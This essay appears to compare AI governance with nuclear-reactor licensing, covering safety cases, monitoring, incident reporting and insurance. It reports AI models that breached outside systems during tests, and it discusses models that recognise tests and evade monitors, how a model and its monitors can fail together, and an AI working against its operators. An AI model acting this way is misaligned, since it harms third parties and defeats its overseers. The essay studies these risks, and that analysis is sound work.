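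Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because if one deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission. He considers government rules essential but wants companies to act sooner, and cites the nuclear industry as an example of successful self-regulation. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because American utilities knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. But the utilities inspected one another while a government regulator had the power to shut them down, so their success doesn't show that companies can manage without a regulator.

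### The argument from Chernobyl

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, make a bleaker argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They contend that anyone who uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. They use Chernobyl to explain what makes some engineering problems so hard. The reactor's processes ran faster than people could react, the margin between normal operation and an explosion was narrow, the reaction amplified itself, and complications in the core gave the operators' actions unexpected effects.

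Before the explosion, the operators let the power fall too low, and xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. They compensated by withdrawing almost all the control rods. That left mainly the xenon and the cooling water to hold the reaction back, so the reactor was at its most vulnerable when the water boiled and the operators pressed the shutdown button.

Of these four features, the narrow margin depends most on reactor physics. Because physicists have measured the share of late neutrons, they know how small an excess turns a slow rise in power into a runaway. No one has measured anything similar for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares infer a narrow margin because they think a superintelligence would pursue a slightly wrong goal very effectively. That could be true, but Chernobyl is not evidence for it. Existing models get many things slightly wrong without killing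 everyone, though Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these models are still too weak for such errors to be fatal.

How far AI amplifies itself also depends on a number. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. The total is then 1 + r + r² + … times the original improvement, and this sum equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the total is twice the original improvement, and at r = 0.9 it is ten times. At r = 1 or above, improvement continues until something runs out, such as chips. The same formula describes neutrons in a reactor, where engineers can measure and adjust r.

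Nobody knows r for AI research or whether it stays constant, but it is probably above zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is evidence of feedback but not of runaway growth, since a reactor with r at 0.5 also has feedback and will never explode.

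The argument about speed also applies to AI, because software can act faster than people can supervise it. But training a model takes weeks or months, which gives its developers many chances to stop. The argument about complications seems to apply best. Chernobyl's designers knew the physics of their reactor and still gave it a shutdown system that could raise its power, while AI developers can't yet explain most of what happens inside their models.

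Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence rather than a licensing system, because they think no developer could honestly pass the test. Strict licensing would have the same effect at first, but it would allow development to resume if someone produced the evidence.

### Deciding what must not happen

Reactor regulators give permission in stages, and an AI regulator would need to do the same, because a model can cause harm before its release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) as less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own use. A licence that covered only public release would therefore miss what Anthropic regards as the larger part of this risk.

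The regulator must then define the unacceptable event. California's SB 53 offers a starting point, defining a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. AI regulators still lack an equivalent of core damage in a reactor, an earlier event that they can count before anyone dies. An agent's unauthorised entry into an outside computer system might serve as one, and several cases occurred in 2026.

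Regulating AI like a nuclear reactor would also require a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe, and no government has set one for AI. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, each developer defines its own tiers of risk and explains which it will accept. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but the thresholds don't specify a probability of disaster. Companies can also revise them. Anthropic had updated two of its own, on automated AI research and on biological and chemical weapons, by the time of its August report.

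Suppose the regulator tolerated one catastrophe in 10,000 years from the whole industry. With 20 licensed models in use, each could cause one in 200,000 years. Tests can't show that a model is anywhere near this safe. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If a billion people each gave the same model one task a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures every day. To show that the model would fail less than once a year, the tester would need more than a trillion tasks without a failure, all resembling real use. Few failures would be catastrophic, but a regulator would still need some reason to believe that the catastrophic ones won't happen.

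### How good is the best safety case so far?

A safety case is supposed to give reasons to believe that a system is safe. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a safety case for AI can use. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable.

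Anthropic's August report comes closest to a published safety case for misalignment. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from narrower misalignment. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. A regulator with a numerical limit on risk would need to know whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

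Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version leaves out.

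An inspector could similarly call a reactor safe because it contains very little fuel. The inspector might be right, but would have learned nothing about whether the containment building works, and would have to repeat the assessment when more fuel arrived. By METR's account, the best available safety case mostly shows that the July models were incapable of catastrophic harm. It doesn't come close to showing that a more capable model from the same company would be safe.

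Measuring ability can be contentious too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR still disagreed months after the models existed, whereas under the reactor model someone with authority would have to settle the question first.

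### Who reviews the case?

METR's reviews are more thorough than any the public could do, but METR can't refuse a licence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its November assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

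A government regulator could read such evidence in confidence and make a binding decision, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to leave the job to outsiders who can't make binding decisions. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them, but companies don't need its approval before release. In the United States, the leading companies have voluntarily committed at the White House to use outside auditors.

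A company's internal reviewers can stop a launch. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved one of its Astra models in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But the managers who appoint internal reviewers can also remove them. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that, that summer, OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks. A nuclear operator can reorganise its safety staff too, but the regulator's inspectors stay in their jobs.

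### When a model and its monitors fail together

Engineers doing a probabilistic risk assessment would combine the claims in a safety case by multiplying failure rates. In an invented example, a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a dangerous goal. The developer's tests would miss such a goal one time in 10, and its monitoring would miss the resulting sabotage one time in 10. The combined risk would be 1 in 10,000.

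But like backup pumps in the same basement, the two safeguards may share a cause of failure. A model may fool the tests because it can tell when someone is checking, and the same skill would help it evade the monitors. If monitoring misses nine out of ten models that fool the tests, the risk of both safeguards failing is about 1 in 1,100. That is nine times what it would be if they failed independently, even though each safeguard's overall failure rate is the same.

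Software engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them all on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. The students had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

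AI models may have even more in common, since companies train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even across companies. Monitoring a model with one from a competitor therefore helps less than one might hope.

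Companies often use a model to monitor related models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million records of model activity, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, more than human staff could read. But if training had led Claude to treat some dangerous action as normal, the copy doing the review might treat it as normal too. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

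Developers can measure the dependence by deliberately training models to be deceptive and seeing which safeguards catch them. This gives them real failure rates for the combined safeguards, though a model that people made deceptive may differ from one that became deceptive by accident. Developers can also reduce the dependence by adding barriers that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as denying an agent a network connection so that it can't attack an outside computer, whatever its goals.

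Even these barriers can fail together. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The testers had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that released models have, as is normal in such tests. Multiplying the chance of a faulty barrier by the chance of a faulty safeguard would therefore have underestimated the risk.

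### Monitoring, reporting and insurance

A licensed operator has to keep monitoring the reactor after start-up. AI companies already log and scan what their models do, but their tools work slowly and miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and announced three incidents in July, then found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. The fourth dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, whereas a reactor's instruments show a rise in power within seconds. A licence could specify which activity a company must record, how quickly it must check the records, and how many planted test cases its monitors must catch.

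Incident reporting is more developed. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Some public bodies also disclose their own incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that this happened in 9 of 43 runs, and that the institute had deliberately left internet access on but no longer does so.

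Much of what outsiders know about incidents still comes from companies' own accounts, the press and occasional hearings. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the US Senate about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and about similar cases across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A nuclear-style system would also need an investigator who can demand the records and share the lessons with every developer. One work in Hatz's review recommends that companies decide in advance which events they must report, so that nobody can redefine an embarrassing event afterwards.

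Chernobyl shows why reporting a fault matters even when it hasn't hurt anyone yet. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania saw that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power. The designers knew about this but did not correct it before the accident or properly warn Chernobyl's operators.

The last step is insurance. Under an American law of 1957, each nuclear site must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Each utility therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others' reactors. The operator is liable even if it wasn't negligent, but the law limits how much the industry must pay, so the public or Congress would bear the rest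 of a very large loss.

AI companies have no insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. No general law requires them to insure against a catastrophe, and some American insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that lawmakers should adapt the nuclear scheme for AI, partly because insurers who share the risk would inspect developers and demand improvements. Such a scheme seems useful for harms costing billions, but it can't work for the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since nobody would be left to pay or collect.

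### Would licences entrench the largest companies?

Preparing an application can be prohibitively expensive. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, spent about $500 million getting its first design ready for the regulator. Large AI companies could afford such a process and might welcome it. Khlaaf objects that AI systems have no unique software components to distinguish them from ordinary software, so a general licence would probably cover too much software and restrict the basic tools of new technology to a privileged few.

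This objection is stronger the more models need a licence. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would make a $5 million project unviable. A regulator could exempt the smaller project unless its model had dangerous abilities, and could publish template safety cases for small firms to reuse. The regulator would need to revise the exemption regularly, because better methods keep making powerful models cheaper to train. At some point a small company will be able to afford to train a dangerous model, and the regulator will have to choose between competition and safety.

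Licensing also gives established companies an incentive to lobby for rules that their rivals can't meet. This is a good reason to keep the regulator independent and to publish its decisions. But leaving standards to the companies wouldn't avoid the problem, because the largest ones would then write the standards themselves. The risk of such lobbying is therefore a better argument for a narrow licence than for no licence.

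### Do AI companies want the rules they invoke?

Khlaaf noted in 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a federal agency to license powerful AI models. Altman had also warned that the EU's AI Act might over-regulate, and that OpenAI would leave Europe if it couldn't comply. Khlaaf saw a contradiction in describing future AI as so dangerous that it needs nuclear-style licences and present AI as too harmless to regulate.

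The two positions can be consistent, since someone may believe both that a future model could cause a catastrophe and that the AI Act imposes the wrong duties for current ones. That defence has weakened as models have improved and begun breaking into real systems. Yet at the White House in September 2026, the heads of the leading companies chose self-regulation over government rules, according to Japan Today. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic did propose some federal regulation, but it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

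This kind of inconsistency is a reason to distrust a company's account of its motives, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. A utility might resist building a costly seawall even though the risk of a tsunami is real. Companies that describe a catastrophic risk while competing to build its source are poor judges of how much evidence is enough, so their resistance strengthens the argument for an outside regulator.

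## Where does the comparison between AI and a reactor break down?

Outside regulators can check a reactor partly because it stays in one place, does one job and takes years to build. None of this is true of an AI model. Most differences between the two make AI harder to govern, though a few make it easier. Critics of the nuclear comparison also point to differences between AI and nuclear weapons that hardly apply to reactors.

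### Many uses and cheap copies

A power reactor mainly produces electricity, so a regulator who refuses a licence knows roughly what society gives up, and other power stations can usually make up the loss. Refusing a licence for an AI model also blocks uses that nobody has thought of yet, so the regulator can't estimate what society would lose.

AI's generality also blurs the line between peaceful and hostile uses. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has such a line and AI doesn't. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States seeks agreements on those terms with nearly 50 countries. But the same AI system that helps chemists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

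Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more reactor fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while no instrument can take a comparable measurement of an AI model.

Regulators also have to decide which models are powerful enough to need a licence. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. Its danger probably does too, so any threshold for a licence will be somewhat arbitrary.

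Copying is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone with a gigabit connection could download in a little over two hours. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border, which intelligence agencies can usually notice. A copied model still needs advanced chips to run at scale, so restricting those chips could limit its use.

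Copies also share their flaws. In 2022 France had about a dozen reactors offline because engineers had found the same kind of corrosion in reactors of similar design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a trick that defeats the safeguards of one will usually defeat them all. But the developer can correct all the copies on its own servers together, so easy copying makes AI easier to govern until the model leaks or the developer releases it, and much harder afterwards.

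### No settled theory of failure

Reactor physicists can calculate how a change in the core will affect its power, but AI developers have no comparable theory. In remarks broadcast by the Boston radio station WBUR (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons because they have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes unpredictability its main objection to comparing AI with electricity or the internet, both of which people understand far better.

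The lack of a theory especially undermines probabilistic risk assessment for AI. A pump does the same job in every plant, so engineers can pool the failure records of thousands of pumps. Most parameters of a neural network have no separate job, so engineers can't keep such records for them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology", reject attempts to put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

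This is a good objection to a numerical limit on risk, but it doesn't rule out licensing. American regulators licensed dozens of reactors before the first full probabilistic risk assessment appeared in 1975. They relied on wide safety margins, containment buildings and sites away from cities. An AI regulator could similarly require barriers that help even without a precise estimate of the risk, such as keeping a model under test off the internet.

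AI is easier to test than a reactor. A developer can run a model millions of times, deliberately try to make it fail and record every number inside it, while engineers cannot repeatedly melt down a power station to study the results. This advantage is limited because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and rare failures may never appear in testing.

### Distant harm, misuse and hostile systems

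Fallout from a reactor accident can travel far. Workers at a Swedish plant detected it from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. But radiation generally weakens with distance, so authorities can evacuate the area around the plant. A malicious program can do as much damage on the other side of the world as it can nearby.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The comparison emphasises disruptions that spread from one connected system to another, for example when fake media weaken trust in elections. Such harm is harder to govern than a reactor accident because one country's regulator can't keep it out and it may be impossible to trace to a particular AI system.

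AI is also easier for customers to misuse, because they use the hazardous technology itself, whereas a reactor's customers receive only electricity and can't cause a meltdown with it. Some of an AI company's customers are criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive message. Both requests are harmless in most contexts, and the model has no information about how the attacker will combine the results.

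They conclude that society should put its main defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email filters. Their argument is persuasive for phishing, but less so for requests that are dangerous in almost any context, such as a request for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. A model can refuse that request without knowing much about the person asking.

The last of these differences would matter most if it proved real. A reactor can surprise its operators, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in the containment building. Suppose a guard locks 99 of a building's 100 doors. Someone who tries one door at random gets in 1% of the time, while a burglar who tries them all gets in every time. Engineers can use the first kind of figure to estimate the risk of accidents, but an AI system that worked against its operators would be more like the burglar. Failure rates from ordinary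 use would then be a poor measure of safety, and adding another imperfect barrier would help less than engineers would calculate from those rates.

### Private companies and the state

Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Private control is a major difference between AI and the bomb, but a smaller one between AI and reactors, because private companies own most American reactors. AI and reactors differ more in who has the expertise. The American government built reactors in its own laboratories before it licensed them to utilities, so it already employed people who understood them. With AI, the companies that a regulator would have to inspect employ most of the experts and own all the strongest models.

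Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A chief executive can decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful when it draws attention to how much responsibility one person holds. She cites members of Congress who want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls in which most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Reactors are a better precedent than bombs here, because the head of a utility needs a regulator's permission to start one.

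Other writers take the nuclear comparison as a reason for the state to take over. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the United States would destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, responds to him in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). Patel agrees that private companies aren't ideal guardians of superintelligence, but thinks the Pentagon isn't either.

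Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation, because AI has thousands of applications and isn't a single self-contained weapon. That comparison better describes how people use AI, but it isn't an argument against licensing, because industrial countries licensed the most dangerous parts of industry without needing to license industry as a whole. Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1852 after many deadly explosions, and Britain began licensing explosives factories under a general law in 1875.

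Patel accepts that some regulation would reduce risk. His stronger objection is that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government couldn't use to seize control. According to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Web Directions' summary of his essay, he worries that leaders could abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security". Officials had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law, against Anthropic. Narrow definitions, such as the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53, can reduce this danger. But they won't restrain a government that ignores them, so courts would also need to review an AI regulator's decisions.

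The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private companies should control AI if it resembles nuclear technology in so many ways. Clark answered that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test what information about nuclear technology its models could provide. That collaboration shows that companies and governments can share the work when the government has secret knowledge of the hazard, but it doesn't show who should decide about hazards that only the company understands.

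### Months between generations

American regulators initially license a reactor for 40 years, and its basic design may change little in that time. AI companies release new models every few months. Amodei has written that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses. An AI model could be obsolete before the end of the 18 months that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now allows for reviewing a new reactor.

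One advantage of AI's rapid change is that a company can replace a flawed model within months and move its customers to the new one. Replacing a power station takes many years and costs billions, which is why Russia still runs several reactors of the Chernobyl type, with modifications. A regulator could use the turnover in AI models to tighten standards with each generation, if it kept the rules general and updated the tests often. On balance, though, the pace makes AI harder to govern, since evidence about one model may be of little use in judging the next.

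### AI as a normal technology

New models appear quickly, but people and organisations may take much longer to change how they work. This distinction is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and reject the idea that it will soon become an uncontrollable superintelligence.

They divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. The last stage is slow because firms must learn to trust the tool, reorganise their work and comply with the law.

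In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's main effects will take decades. According to one slide, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, and use has grown since, but they show why counting users can exaggerate how much work AI does.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. They would give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and add automatic cut-offs. Many people worried about superintelligence expect such systems to gain power anyway, so they concentrate on giving them good goals. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI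 does, and that businesses will mostly want this because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. But even a speculative risk can justify precautions. If the astronomers had been unable to take better measurements, a 2% chance would have been a good reason to prepare.

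They are optimistic mainly because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. No one would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly. This argument is convincing for a system that misunderstands its instructions, because the mistake will show up early, but much less convincing for one that behaves well until it has more power.

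Kapoor and Narayanan are aware of this objection and call deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. These are real advantages, but METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that the problem is far from solved.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about harms that don't require a rogue system, such as inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power. Limiting advanced AI to a few trusted companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Sharing AI widely would spread power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Because the two camps are unlikely to agree, Kapoor and Narayanan favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their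 main priority is making society more resilient.

### Does local harm prevent a race?

Kapoor and Narayanan accept nuclear power as the right comparison for AI accidents, though they reject the comparison between civilian AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. A country with unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself, and fear of accidents produced a backlash that held the industry back. By the same reasoning, a government gains little by letting its hospitals and factories use unsafe AI.

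The nuclear history supports them only in part, because publicity matters at least as much as where the harm falls. Germany shut its reactors after an accident in Japan, so a backlash doesn't require local harm. People need only hear about an accident and think it could happen to them. The Soviet government kept a serious accident at a Leningrad reactor secret in 1975 and went on building reactors of the same type, including those at Chernobyl.

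Kapoor and Narayanan's examples fit this explanation. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is clear which company's car it was. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and later closed. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more compelling, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds caused. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

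Events in 2026 suggest that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, can be closer to social media than to reactors. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the victims were not the people running the tests, and one break-in went unnoticed for months. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported even in Europe. It discusses OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers worldwide. A company has less reason to be careful if others bear the harm and may never find out who caused it.

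The argument also depends on a distinction between developing AI and using it. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in 2025 that the United States and China were competing to build better models, but saw no rush to use them carelessly. But AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, so competing to build better models also involves competing to use them.

Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan leave out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to hurry. WBUR reported in March 2026 that the American military wanted no limits on how it could use AI. Nuclear power therefore seems a fair comparison for an AI system that runs in one hospital or factory, but a poor one for military systems or agents that can act across the internet.

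### The case that AI is not normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow adoption doesn't show that AI is a normal technology. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and later stop following the pattern of earlier technologies. This criticism is fair, because both sides can expect a slow start. The reply nevertheless allows that Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be right, since good defences are even more important if AI is abnormal.

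*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that too. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that people will supervise the machines, but this works only while people supervise better than other machines do.

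Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that the economy looked normal in May 2026, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. But he thinks AI that can improve itself would have no precedent, since earlier technologies such as cars never redesigned themselves. He reports that Clark saw a 60% chance of such self-improvement by 2028. METR's finding about faster research at Anthropic makes self-improvement by then somewhat more plausible.

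Replying to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers do. They cite automated tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any human. Those tools were free to everyone and became a standard part of defence.

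In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they reject nuclear-style control. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, while the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which new models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to keep growing, and ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. That demand is reasonable, but even a delay of a few months could be valuable if attackers can act at once and defenders such as hospitals take years to adapt.

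"AI is normal" thus combines several claims that need separate evidence, since AI could be normal in its economic effects and still pose unusual problems for safety regulators. Economic data up to May 2026 support the claim that businesses adopt AI slowly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model will deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon.

### Can an analogy be useful without a close match?

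Hatz's review of 43 works offers a different defence of nuclear comparisons. Hatz found the works by searching three academic databases and the web in English and following up references. They fall into four groups:

- **The early nuclear years.** Some works study the period when scientists could foresee the bomb but nobody had built one. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind.
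- **Rivalry between states.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. In their proposal, each power refrains from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt.
- **International institutions.** Many works consider a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and most stress that software is harder to inspect than nuclear material.
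- **Domestic safety rules.** These works draw on reactor licensing, liability and incident reporting.

Hatz finds that nuclear history can help in three ways even if it doesn't closely resemble AI. It offers concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how the two cases differ. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finally, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered giving up control of the most dangerous technology of the 1940s.

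The review's selection criteria bias it towards this conclusion. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage closely with a nuclear case, which probably excluded anyone who had examined the analogy and decided that it taught nothing. Hatz also mentions that nuclear history is a single case, so nobody can tell which of its features caused a policy to succeed or fail.

Even so, the finding is a good defence of using nuclear history in research, because a researcher who borrows the idea of deterrence can check whether it works for AI and learn something if it doesn't. It is a weaker defence of using the analogy to justify a law. A rule copied from nuclear regulation works only if AI resembles reactors in the respect the rule depends on. Requiring developers to prove safety suits any technology whose worst accident is too severe to learn from, even one physically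 unlike a reactor. A numerical limit on risk also needs reliable failure rates, which AI doesn't have. The fourth group of works mostly proposes rules borrowed from nuclear regulation, so Hatz's defence helps it least.

Nuclear history can make bold ideas about AI easier to discuss, including misguided ones. It can make international control seem possible, but it can also make a crash programme seem necessary. Gibbons recalls that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. A few months later, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

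### Toaster, reactor, bomb and AI

Comparing one feature at a time avoids having to choose a single analogy. AI is about as easy to use as a toaster, and private developers build it, as they do many reactors, but its worst possible harm may be closer to that of a nuclear bomb. Unlike all three, AI is easy to copy and could work against its operators.

| Feature | Toaster | Reactor | Bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
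| Uses | One | Mainly electricity | Destruction and deterrence | Thousands, many still unknown |
| Making another | Cheap, but needs a factory | Years of construction | Needs scarce fissile material | Hours to copy, but needs chips to run |
| Understanding of failures | Short list of known faults | Good physics, less certainty about people and shared causes | Good physics, with some surprises | No settled theory |
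| Worst harm | A fire that may spread to neighbours | A contaminated region | Destroyed cities and perhaps a nuclear winter | Disputed, up to human extinction |
| Deliberate misuse | Rarely serious | Difficult for outsiders | Few can obtain one | Possible for ordinary users |
| Could work against its operator | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Main developers | Private companies | Private and state companies | Governments | Private companies |
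| Time between generations | Years, with little change | Decades | Years to decades | Months |

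## When does restricting a technology work?

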